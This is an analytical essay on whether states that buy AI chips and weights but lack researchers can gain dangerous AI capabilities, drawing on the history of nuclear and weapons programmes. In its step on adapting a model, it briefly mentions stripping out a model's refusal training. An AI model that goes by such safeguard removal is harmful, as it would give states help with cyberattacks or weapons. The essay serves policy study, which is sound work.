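# Can a state that buys compute but lacks researchers build dangerous AI capabilities?

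## What a state can buy and what it must supply itself

To obtain advanced AI, a state with a large budget but few AI researchers of its own can buy specialised chips and try to train a model on them, download a model that a foreign company has already trained, rent access to a system hosted abroad, or pay foreign specialists to come and do the work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that more governments are pursuing their own AI capacity, while large-scale computing and the development of advanced models remain concentrated in a few countries. The security question is whether any combination of these options can give such a state an AI system that seriously helps it do harm, or whether its lack of researchers prevents this.

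### What is for sale

An AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it has learned. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of what states without a leading AI company can do for themselves.

Training produces the model's weights. The developer feeds the model text, compares its guess at each next fragment with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. According to Stanford HAI, leading models train on tens of trillions of fragments in runs that can last more than 100 days, and the largest runs draw more than 100 million watts. The resulting model is good at continuing text and little else. Post-training is a further round of training, with chosen examples and graded answers,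 that teaches the model to follow instructions or adapts it to a particular job. Inference is running the finished model to get answers.

All of this uses compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. It is usually measured in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, explains in its *Topic Overview* (2026) that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand exceeds supply.

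Running a model takes far less compute than making one. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 fills 2.8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 35 of them, costing roughly a million dollars, can just hold the file. A working installation needs more than that, but almost any government could afford one. For comparison, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026.

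Some developers publish open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. The method behind them mostly stays private. Of the 95 notable models Stanford HAI counted for 2025, developers released 80 without their training code and only four with fully open code.

### Four dangerous capabilities

An AI system has a dangerous capability if it can give serious help with cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, military or repressive operations, or the automation of AI research. A state would need to buy different things for these capabilities, so they should be considered separately, though discussions of "dangerous AI" often group them together.

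Cyberattack is the dangerous capability closest to pure software. The attacker needs a model that is good with code, chips to run it on, and someone to pick targets and check results. At small scale, compute hardly matters. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a report by the British government's cyber security centre in which one full attempt on a simulated company network cost about £65.

A handful of chips may be enough to run a model that can give advice on biological and chemical weapons, but the weapons are physical, so somebody still has to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work.

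Military and repressive uses depend on the state's own data, such as sensor feeds, intercepted messages, camera footage and police files. A government may well want a model for these uses that outsiders can neither inspect nor predict. *Datacenter Delusions*, Anton Leicht's essay on national compute plans, gives this as one reason to train narrow models at home. Officers and engineers then have to fit the model into weapons, command posts and police work.

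Automating AI research means having AI systems design, run and interpret the experiments that lead to better AI systems. Of the four, it needs the most compute, since many of the experiments are themselves training runs. It also requires a model nearly as capable as a frontier model, which is one of the most capable in existence at a given date.

### Where the chips and the researchers are

The world had about 17.1 million H100-equivalents of AI compute at the end of 2025, by Stanford HAI's count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, in October 2026 and from customs records and production data, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves roughly 18% for all other countries. An older Epoch AI count used a different measure, large clusters as of May 2025, but found a broadly similar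 split, with about three-quarters in the United States and 15% in China.

These figures count machines by location, and a government does not control a machine merely because it is on its soil. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. The owner is often not the user, since most frontier developers rent the chips they train on. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds that customers can use many of the largest systems remotely from another country. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, write that when industry is foreign-owned, having a factory or company headquarters on a state's territory is not enough to establish government control. A foreign-owned data centre may therefore add a good deal to a country's compute statistics without much increasing what its government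 can do.

Researchers are harder to count. Stanford HAI uses a dataset of "top AI authors and inventors", whom the compilers identify from published research, data repositories and new models. The dataset leaves out China. For 2025 it lists 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany, about 3,430 in Saudi Arabia and about 3,090 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

A talent-poor state is one with money to buy AI inputs but few residents who have trained or adapted large models. Whether the Gulf states qualify depends partly on the measure. The UAE looks ordinary relative to its population, with 28.4 authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants, slightly more than France, but the United States has about seventy times as many in total. The total seems the better guide for training, because a large model needs a team of a certain size however small the country is. However,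 the dataset also includes specialists in fields such as medical imaging and hardware, and it has no figure for people who have trained a large model. "Talent-poor" is a matter of degree, and the Gulf states are probably not the extreme case.

The Gulf states are, however, the best-documented buyers. They offer energy and capital to attract AI developers, and the Carnegie Endowment ranks the UAE alongside the United States at the top of its list of places to build, largely because big projects move fastest there. Citing their record does not imply that they have hostile aims. Both the UAE and Qatar work closely with Washington. The United States loosened its export controls on the UAE in July 2026 (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026), and by November the two Gulf states and Israel were deepening their cooperation on AI with the Trump administration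 (Al-Monitor, *Middle East allies sign US AI pact*, 2026). These ties give them licences, engineers and corporate partners that a hostile state would have to do without, so what they achieve with bought chips is likely to be near the upper end of what a buyer short of talent can manage.

### From purchase to harm in five steps

Chips, weights and hired people do different jobs, and they matter at different points between the purchase and the harm.

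1. **Acquire.** The state gets hold of chips and of a model to run on them. Open weights cost nothing to download. Chips need money and usually an exporter's permission, though there are ways round the permission. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025. A buyer can also rent. As the compute researcher Lennart Heim pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a missile has to be in its owner's possession, whereas a user can dial in to a chip from anywhere. Training a new model also belongs to this step. It is a way of acquiring weights, and much the hardest one.

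2. **Run.** The state keeps the model working on machines that it controls. That takes electricity, cooling, networking and engineers who can keep a cluster up, a more common skill than training a model. A state that only rents can lose everything at this point. In June 2026 the American government ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones and, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, it switched the models off for everyone. Nobody can switch off a downloaded file in this way.

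3. **Adapt.** The state changes the model to suit its purpose: it post-trains the model on its own data, strips out the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, or connects it to other software. This requires the weights and some chips, and above all people who have done it before. Hired foreigners have their most obvious value here and in training.

4. **Apply.** Somebody uses the model's output to break into a network, make a pathogen, guide a weapon or track a dissident. More chips help with a large hacking campaign and hardly at all in a laboratory. The people who count are intruders, biologists, officers and policemen, and a state may have plenty of these while having no AI researchers.

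5. **Keep up.** Chips wear out and models fall behind. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Josh You calculates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. A state that buys the same quantity every year would therefore see its share of new compute fall to 40% of the starting level after one year and 16% after two. It can stay level only by spending more each year or by buying better chips as they come out, and the seller has to agree every time.

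### Three targets

How far along these steps a state must go depends on what it wants, and governments (and their critics) are often vague about this.

The most ambitious target is to match the frontier, which Leicht thinks takes huge amounts of compute and a corresponding supply of top-tier talent. Writing in 2025, he judged that every ambitious attempt to catch up had failed, with the possible exception of Elon Musk's company xAI. Chinese developers have come closer since then, but China does not lack researchers. Woodward and Rogoyski reach a similar view based on cost. The price of training a leading model grows two- to three-and-a-half-fold a year, and they think only a handful of states could train models at the leaders' pace. They consider control over inference feasible.

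A state can also settle for last year's capability, which advances as fast as the frontier does. If other developers keep publishing good weights, the state needs only to keep downloading them and to own enough chips. It then depends on foreign companies' decisions about what to publish.

The lowest target is enough capability to do harm. Unlike the other targets, it depends on the task rather than on rivals' models. If a certain level of help enables a novice to carry out a step in making a pathogen, that level will still be enough when better models appear, so a state that is falling steadily behind the frontier can still reach it given time. Cyberattack is a partial exception, because defenders also use new models, and flaws that attackers could exploit last year may be patched this year.

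Evidence that a state that buys compute but lacks researchers will never catch up is weak evidence that it will never be dangerous.

### Does capability come with the purchase?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), by an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, makes the boldest case that money now buys capability. It argues that wealth and population used to underpin a state's influence, but that a large group of capable AI agents rivals a skilled workforce, "effectively turning capital into labor". Power would then depend on how good a state's AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them on, and a state without enough skilled people could buy the labor it lacks. A simpler argument for the same view, which needs no forecast, is that the skill of the people who trained a model is already in its weights, so whoever has the file benefits from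 that skill.

Others argue that a state does not acquire know-how by buying the technology. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, list a skilled workforce among the limits on a nation's AI growth, and say a state can raise this limit only slowly and at high cost. They compare AI with air power, where a country that buys fighters it cannot design or build will always rely on a foreign partner. The comparison fits the last of the five steps well, but the others less well, because a country that depends on a partner for its fighters can still fly them and drop bombs.

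Neither work tests its claim. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe where AI may lead, and Clancy and Naugle offer a diagram of causes in which a state can still draw on foreign models and recruits. The two positions differ on how much of the work still needs people with tacit knowledge, which is skill gained through practice that documents do not fully convey, and on whether an AI system can now replace those people.

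The record for AI covers only a few years, but states have tried for decades to buy their way to nuclear, biological and advanced conventional weapons, and their situation was similar in several respects. The buyers often had plenty of money but few specialists. They bought equipment, documents and foreign experts, which correspond fairly well to chips, weights and hired researchers. Suppliers tried to stop them by controlling the scarce physical input, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium in this respect.

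The comparison may mislead because a state can copy software perfectly but cannot copy fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. A state that buys centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, still has to produce every kilogram itself, and each weakness in its workforce affects the output. A state that downloads a model receives a finished product identical to the original and can make a thousand more copies within hours. The history of weapons imports has no close parallel to this. That history should be a better guide to training a model, or to working in a laboratory with a model's advice, than to running a model that someone else has trained.

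## Why imported technology needs skilled people

The Soviet Union tried to copy an American design for its first atomic bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki two months later. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave their work top priority. They still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original, as Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995). Producing plutonium in a country ruined by war took some of that time, but the design work was also slow.

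### What the bomb designers could not write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi, two social scientists at Edinburgh, think Fuchs's papers lacked tacit knowledge. In their full study, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), they contrast it with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and pass on in a document or computer file. Riding a bicycle takes tacit knowledge. Hardly anyone can write down how to do it, so children learn by trying, with somebody there to show them. MacKenzie and Spinardi ask how far the same is true of designing a nuclear weapon.

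MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories, including designers and the computing experts who supported them. They kept to unclassified matters, so they asked how designers work rather than about the features of particular weapons.

The bomb designers had the fastest computers in the world and simulation programs of up to a million lines. If explicit knowledge could be enough for anyone, it should have been enough for them, but they said it was not. Even the best programs left out major pieces of physics, and designers were content if a bomb's measured explosive power came within 25% of the prediction. Putting instruments in the most interesting places would have stopped a bomb from working, so tests gave designers only an overall result, which several different models could explain. They therefore relied on what they called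 judgement, a feel for which parts of a program to trust and for how a weapon would respond to heat, age or the quirks of production. One designer tried to put all this into a classified textbook but could not. A recruit with the right physics had to work alongside senior colleagues for about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. In the late 1980s the whole country had between fifty and seventy good designers.

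Production also depended on judgement. Parts picked up nicks and scratches that might or might not matter, and designers had to decide 150 to 200 such cases a month for each type of weapon.

The Soviet and British bomb programmes also suggest that imported knowledge needs skilled people to use it. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, said that his people had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments despite having Fuchs's information. Britain had more than documents, because about twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They compiled from memory a manual for duplicating the Nagasaki bomb, and could list its components and explain its principle. But they had seen only parts of the work between them, and none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not attack. Explosive castings shrank unevenly in their moulds, and the team eventually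 filled the gaps with PVC tape. The British bomb took five years, occupied more than a thousand staff by the end, and differed from the bomb it was supposed to copy.

MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore concluded that the world could partly forget how to make nuclear weapons. If designers retired without successors, their skill would be lost, and after perhaps two generations a state would have to reinvent the bomb even if it still had every drawing. Something similar happened on a small scale when the United States found that it could no longer make a material used in its own warheads, code-named Fogbank, because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million, according to Gilli and Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019).

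The interviews are not neutral evidence, because a ban on nuclear tests was under discussion and designers who wanted to keep testing had a reason to say that computers could not replace experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this problem and answer that neither the laboratory staff who favoured a ban nor the computing experts denied the role of tacit knowledge. I think a different limitation is more serious.

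The designers had spent their careers on small, highly refined weapons that work close to the point of failure, and a cruder, heavier bomb leaves more room for error. MacKenzie and Spinardi do not rule out that somebody willing to take short cuts could build one fairly quickly. Outsiders can also get a long way on paper. *How three students designed an atomic bomb*, published in Nautilus, describes how three young physicists with no weapons experience designed a bomb for the Livermore laboratory in the 1960s using only unclassified material, though they did not have to build it.

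### What a buyer must already have

Documents are not enough because some knowledge is tacit. Buyers also differ in absorptive capacity, which is an organisation's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and use it. This is why the same documents, machines or advisers help one buyer a great deal and another hardly at all. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who studied companies, made the term standard in 1990. Their main point was that absorptive capacity depends on what the organisation already knows, so a company that does its own research can follow other people's research.

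Gilli and Gilli count laboratories, test sites, factories, skilled workers and the lessons of earlier projects as absorptive capacity for weapons. The Soviet Union had plenty of all these but could still fall short on a single item. A spy ring gave it information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but making them required computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any it could build. A state with less industry would face this problem repeatedly, and it is also the state most likely to buy technology abroad.

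In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025), the political scientist Alexander Montgomery puts these obstacles in order by dividing the spread of weapons-relevant technology into four stages.

| Stage | What happens | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | New users get access to the technology | Export controls, cyber security, sabotage, monitoring |
| Adoption | They put it into production or wide use | Missing tacit knowledge, complexity, low absorptive capacity, a poor fit with local industry |
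| Integration | They change their existing systems to include it | Complicated systems, poor governance, no manufacturing at home, weak motivation |
| Stabilisation | Other states try to contain or reverse the spread | Here the limits are the responses themselves, such as arms control and stronger norms |

Buying a technology completes only the diffusion stage. Montgomery thinks new technology usually has a small net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons because of the later stages and other states' reactions. The scheme helps identify where a purchase might fail, but it is less useful for predicting whether it will, because it doesn't weight the obstacles and lists so many that one can always be found to explain a failure afterwards.

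### Why copying has become harder

Gilli and Gilli argue that latecomers now gain less from copying weapons that others paid to invent, because weapons have become so much more complex. Many scholars of international relations have assumed that latecomers have an advantage, and that globalisation and computer espionage have increased it. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 runs on 5.6 million. Each added part can interfere with others, and engineers discover most of these conflicts by building, testing and repairing. On a stealth aircraft, three screws that stick out less than an eighth of an inch can spoil its ability to hide from radar.

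Complexity also spreads knowledge across more people. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth aircraft, while more than 6,000 have worked on the F-35. A defector from a team that large takes only a fraction of the know-how.

The main comparison is between Imperial Germany and present-day China. In 1906 Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building advanced warships, and its naval chief had obstructed domestic research on the turbines the new type needed. Germany still caught up within three to five years. German firms could apply their knowledge of steel and chemicals to armour and shells. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets hit their targets at almost the same rate, 2.45% for the British and 2.3% for the Germans.

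China began its stealth fighter programme in the 1990s with far better access to foreign technology, a fast-growing budget and large-scale computer espionage. Gilli and Gilli judge that, twenty years later, its aircraft was still inferior to the American F-22. Japan's F-2 fighter turned out no better than the American F-16 it was based on and cost at least twice as much to produce, despite Japan's wealth, its electronics industry and decades of working with the Americans.

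Two main cases cannot establish a general rule, and the Chinese one stops in 2018. More importantly, Gilli and Gilli use a very high standard, asking whether China matched the best fighter in the world. An aircraft that falls short of the F-22 may still outmatch those of most of China's neighbours. China also had considerable success with foreign technology once it had the factories to use it, which fits the idea of absorptive capacity well. Testimony to the USCC, an American congressional commission on China, attributed the improvement in Chinese weapons to better domestic production combined with access to foreign technology (*Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, 2014).

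### The centrifuge

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and a former State Department adviser, studied a different machine, the gas centrifuge, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014).

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the kind that a bomb needs. Almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas and feed it into a tube, called the rotor, that spins at very high speed. The heavier atoms concentrate near the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant passes it through a long series of them.

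Kemp studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen, and drew on formerly secret American and British government studies. He found that technology was a real barrier at first, but that this barrier faded in the 1970s and 1980s. Fourteen countries obtained centrifuges with what he calls "only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). The basic design has not changed since the 1960s, while the general engineering ability of states has grown.

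The required team is small. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp as writing that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run off one diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million. The wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, which used an older method on a far larger scale, employed some 12,000 people.

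Suppose a state obtains a drawing of a centrifuge. Its engineers can learn the dimensions, the materials and how the parts fit together, but not why the designers chose one alloy over another, or which tolerances are vital and which are just habit. They also have to build machines, break them and build more to learn how to balance a rotor so that it does not shake itself to pieces, and which parts wear out after a month of running.

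Pakistan's centrifuge program suggests that a buyer can lose time by importing a design beyond its abilities when a simpler one would do. Pakistan had been planning a machine with a single rotor, but gave it up for a design that the metallurgist A. Q. Khan had stolen from Urenco, a European enrichment company. Urenco had already abandoned the design, and Khan's plans were incomplete and partly wrong. The stolen design joined several rotor sections with flexible bellows and had to run above the speeds at which a rotor starts to vibrate violently, while the single-rotor machine would have stayed below them. Montgomery reports Kemp's estimate that the imported design took six years to complete, against an average of two for the simple machines that other states developed themselves. The comparison is imperfect because the stolen design was more ambitious and the other states may have had better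 engineers.

A country can also gain know-how by bringing in someone who has it. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, had worked on centrifuges as a captive in the Soviet Union. After his release in 1956, American officials persuaded him to repeat his Soviet work at the University of Virginia. In *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, Wood, Glaser and Kemp trace a new generation of American and European machines to that work. Zippe himself knew much of what mattered, as no single engineer on the F-35 could. However, the countries that benefited also had strong industries of their own.

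Kemp concludes that controls on technology cannot be the main defence against the spread of nuclear weapons. Nearly any state could build basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled materials, and a small secret plant is very hard to detect, so he wants governments to address the reasons states seek the bomb. He would keep some export controls because they hold back more advanced centrifuges and other routes to a weapon. States still face a barrier because they "must know how to run a research and development program", as he told MIT News in *3 Questions*. He thinks Libya and possibly Iraq could not run one.

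"Nearly any state" is a broader claim than the cases support. Italy and Sweden are among the countries that developed centrifuges independently, and neither was short of engineers. A centrifuge also makes only the material for a bomb, so a state that builds one still faces the design problems that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe.

### When practice matters most

Kemp's findings and Gilli and Gilli's can both be right, probably because a basic centrifuge is so different from a stealth fighter. Kemp's fourteen countries also needed practice, but only about two years of it from a few dozen people, and much of the work was ordinary mechanical engineering. Gilli and Gilli describe work that takes thousands of people and decades.

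One difference between fighters and centrifuges is that every system in a fighter has to work with all the others. A centrifuge has few parts, and a plant consists mostly of copies of the same machine, so a team that has built one working centrifuge has solved most of the problem.

Centrifuge engineers can also learn from failure much more easily than bomb designers could. They can wreck a rotor, look at the pieces and try again, whereas bomb designers could run only a limited number of tests and could not see inside them. People need fewer failures to learn from when theory predicts the outcome well. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed said they understood the fusion stage of a hydrogen bomb better than the fission stage that sets it off. Of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, three made the step faster than the Americans had.

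It also matters whether the target is fixed or moving. A centrifuge of 1960s quality will still enrich uranium for a bomb, however much other centrifuges improve, but a fighter has to beat the enemy's current fighter. Kemp asks whether states reached a fixed level of ability, while Gilli and Gilli ask whether they caught up with a leader that kept improving.

Finally, what the seller delivers matters. These studies all examine states trying to make something, but a buyer of finished fighters, as in Clancy and Naugle's comparison, skips most of the trial and error.

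### What this predicts for AI

If the same pattern holds for AI, buyers will be more disappointed by purchases that still require a lot of trial and error on their part than by finished products.

Training a large model from scratch looks more like the fighter case than the centrifuge case. The developer makes many choices about data, software and hardware that affect one another, and the frontier keeps advancing while others try to match it. Buying chips doesn't provide the experience needed to make these choices well. One important difference from the fighter is that developers can test many choices on small models first, where mistakes waste little compute. The better these tests predict the results of the large run, the less a newcomer's inexperience should matter.

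Post-training an existing model should be closer to the centrifuge case, because a small team can try something, check the model's answers and try again at modest cost. A state with few skilled researchers might do it badly at first but well enough later.

Buyers' results should fall least short of expectations when they run downloaded weights, because the weights already contain the results of the developer's trial and error. In Montgomery's terms, downloading the weights completes diffusion and much of adoption, but the buyer still has to do the integration.

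The prediction could be wrong in either direction. If a state with few skilled people trained a model near the frontier using little more than bought chips and published papers, that would be strong evidence against it. So would a state that downloaded a good model and could not get useful work out of it even on a purely digital task.

The argument also assumes that people have to do the practising. In 2019, before any of today's models existed, Gilli and Gilli judged that AI could complement human creativity and intuition but could not replace them. If an AI system can now do the practising, that would make the most difference in training.

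## Management and political interference in weapons programmes

Kemp doubted that Libya, and possibly Iraq, could run a research programme at all, which is a separate problem from lacking skill or practice. Iraq had trained physicists, plenty of money and well-equipped laboratories, yet it produced almost nothing usable in a bomb. The political scientist Jacques Hymans (2012) builds a general theory on such cases in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, arguing that rulers in the developing world often unintentionally thwart their own nuclear programmes by undermining the professionalism of their scientists and engineers. If so, a state with few researchers may also waste the ones it has.

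### Seventeen attempts at the bomb

Nuclear weapons projects begun since 1970 have succeeded less often and taken longer than earlier ones, even though the science is decades old and much of the equipment is for sale. All seven states that began a dedicated project before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began one from 1970 onwards, only three had succeeded when Hymans wrote, and they had needed about 17 years on average.

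| Began | State | Outcome by 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | United States | Bomb after 3 years |
| 1945 | Soviet Union | Bomb after 4 years |
| 1946 | Britain | Bomb after 6 years |
| 1954 | France | Bomb after 6 years |
| 1955 | China | Bomb after 9 years |
| 1958 | Israel | Bomb after 15 years |
| 1964 | India | Bomb after 10 years |
| 1970 | Libya | Ended without a bomb after 33 years |
| 1970 | South Korea | Ended without a bomb after 8 years |
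| 1972 | Pakistan | Bomb after 18 years |
| 1974 | South Africa | Bomb after 5 years |
| 1974 | Yugoslavia | Ended without a bomb after 13 years |
| 1978 | Brazil | Ended without a bomb after 12 years |
| 1980 | North Korea | Bomb after 29 years |
| 1982 | Iraq | Ended without a bomb after 9 years |
| 1985 | Iran | Undecided after 26 years |
| 2001 | Syria | Ended without a bomb after 6 years |

Hymans measures each project from the date a state's leaders decided to pursue the bomb to its first successful nuclear test or, for the few states that put untested bombs into service, to the date they did so. He counts a failed project as ending when the state gave up. He took most of his dates from a list by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, and left out states that only explored the idea, such as Sweden and Switzerland. He also dropped Argentina, which in his view never had a weapons project,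 and counted Yugoslavia because its president, Tito, ordered a bomb in 1974. He added Syria, whose project became known only in 2007, and dated North Korea's success to its 2009 test because its 2006 test had failed.

Hymans warns that all lists of this kind are "quite unreliable", because states still hide much of what they did and compilers define a project differently. He adds that the other lists show the same trends. The difference in success rates is large enough that a few errors would not erase it. If the ten successes had been distributed at random among the 17 projects, the chance of all seven early projects succeeding would have been only about 1 in 160. The average durations are much weaker evidence. The later average is based on three projects, which took 5, 18 and 29 years. The quickest of these, South Africa's, was faster than every earlier project except the American and Soviet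 ones.

"Failure" is also a loose category, since it covers any state that gave up, for whatever reason. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist who studies nuclear assistance, raised this problem in a published discussion of the book (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, 2013). He suggests that Brazil had less need of a bomb because its surroundings became safer while its project was under way, and that this may have contributed to its slow progress.

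### From weak institutions to poor work

Hymans borrows two types of state from the sociologist Max Weber. In a legal-rational state, rules and settled habits limit how far politicians can interfere in officials' technical work. In a neo-patrimonial state, a ruler governs through personal ties and favours, and institutional limits on interference are weak. Most states fall somewhere between the two.

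The theory begins with a neo-patrimonial ruler who wants a bomb. Nothing stops such a ruler from giving orders on technical matters, and Hymans writes in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) that the bureaucracy practically expects them. The ruler usually tries to motivate the scientists with rewards and threats. They soon learn that it is safer to stay quiet than to argue, so they promise what their superiors want to hear and blame each other when they fail to deliver. Politics then drives decisions that should depend on test results. The more a ruler wants the bomb, the more he interferes, which can slow the project down.

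Respect for professional autonomy, in Hymans's sense, requires a government to give its scientists ample resources, let them control how they work and win their emotional commitment, usually through national pride. A rich state can easily provide the resources but may fail at the rest, which would explain why wealth has been a poor guide to success. The states that built the bomb had a lower average income per head when they started than the states that failed. China built a bomb despite a famine during its project, while Iraq and Libya spent oil money for years without building one.

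Scientists can have autonomy in a weapons programme without living in a democracy. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) cites the historian David Holloway's finding that Soviet physicists kept their autonomy inside the bomb project, even though Stalin ran a police state.

Hymans also considers simpler explanations. Later starters did not lack experience with nuclear technology. Most had run a research reactor for years before deciding to build a bomb, whereas the first three states had begun with almost nothing. Success also did not depend on steady support from political leaders. Several French prime ministers tried to set aside the December 1954 decision to build a bomb, but France still tested one in February 1960.

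### Iraq and China

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor. Saddam Hussein responded by releasing his best nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from house arrest and ordering a secret weapons project. According to Hymans, the project went well for a while because the attack had stirred the scientists' patriotism.

Then Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took control. According to *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs, 2013), he switched the project from May 1987 from electromagnetic separation, which sorts uranium atoms with powerful magnets, to centrifuges. He set teams of scientists against one another and made them repeat work others had already done. Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, thought the first machine would take two years, but he was frightened and told Kamel one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the expensive rotor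 cracked on its first run.

The engineers Kemp studied also broke rotors, and they learned from the pieces. People can learn this way only if they have time to examine what went wrong and can safely admit it. Kamel's deadline left Obeidi's team little chance to learn from its broken rotors. Bad management may therefore do harm partly by preventing people from acquiring tacit knowledge.

Iraq had spent about $1 billion on its nuclear weapons programme over nearly ten years when the Gulf War interrupted it in 1991. It had produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it weapons grade. International inspectors then found large, well-stocked secret facilities, and many observers concluded that Iraq had been months from a bomb. Hymans thinks that a motivated and professional team could probably have built one with that equipment in a couple of years, but that by 1991 Iraq's scientists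 were exhausted, cynical and divided.

China had much less to work with. It was poor and isolated, and it seemed unlikely to succeed even though the Soviet Union had helped at first. Its project leader, General Nie Rongzhen, chose people for their expertise while the rest of the Maoist state chose them for their politics. He often said, "As a manager, I am a servant." China tested its first bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of its own target.

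Those three years probably mattered a great deal. In 1966 Mao began the Cultural Revolution, and the authorities sent leading nuclear scientists to work on pig farms. Hymans argues that if Nie had met his schedule rather than beaten it, China would have entered the Cultural Revolution without a bomb and probably ended it without one. The Chinese nuclear submarine project, still unfinished in 1966, suffered badly. This comparison is some of Hymans's best evidence, because the two projects had the same ruler and much the same economy but faced different amounts of interference.

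### What Saddam and Gaddafi did not know

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, reached a somewhat different diagnosis after studying Iraqi and Libyan archives. In the War on the Rocks article *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), she argues that such dictators weaken formal institutions to prevent challenges to their power, which leaves the state unable to plan, carry out and review a complicated project. The ruler knows no nuclear physics and has no independent body to check the scientists' reports, so he can believe for years that a failing programme is going well.

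In 1985 Iraq's leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline. There was a lot of shouting inside the programme, but nobody would tell Saddam. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed another agency, which was headed by Kamel. Saddam then put Kamel in charge of the whole programme.

Braut-Hegghammer therefore treats Kamel's role as a result of the programme's failure, while Hymans treats Kamel as the main cause. She also finds that scientists ran both countries' programmes most of the time without interference from the ruler. She thinks Iraq's programme was beginning to make progress after its reorganisation, partly because Kamel ignored Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad. In her view, Iraq would most likely have had a bomb by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.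 In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) she had already written that Iraq stood on the threshold of a nuclear capability despite gross inefficiencies. Hymans disagrees and says the programme had crumbled from within before the war.

Both accounts agree on how little Iraq had produced by 1991, though nobody can know what it would have done in a decade of peace. They differ on what Saddam should have done. If interference was the problem, he needed to leave his scientists alone, but if nobody was checking their work, leaving them alone would have prolonged the failure.

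Libya achieved even less than Iraq. The Arms Control Association's review of Braut-Hegghammer's book attributes this to Gaddafi's dismantling of most state institutions in the 1970s. Scientists often did not come to work, and the regime could not simply dismiss them because it had so few. It hired foreigners, including many Egyptians, some of whom went on strike in 1977 and apparently won better conditions. Laboratory equipment broke and nobody knew how to repair it. Staff left other equipment unopened for fear that the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it. Sand clogged the research reactor's pipes because the Libyans could not filter the cooling water.

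Libya later bought a complete kit for an enrichment plant from A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. When inspectors came to remove the equipment after Gaddafi gave up the project in 2003, they found much of it still in its packing crates. The purchase produced nothing, but it is weaker evidence about management than the Iraqi case. Libya was so short of scientists, technicians and reliable electricity that even excellent managers might have failed there.

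### Fast dictatorships and idle scientists

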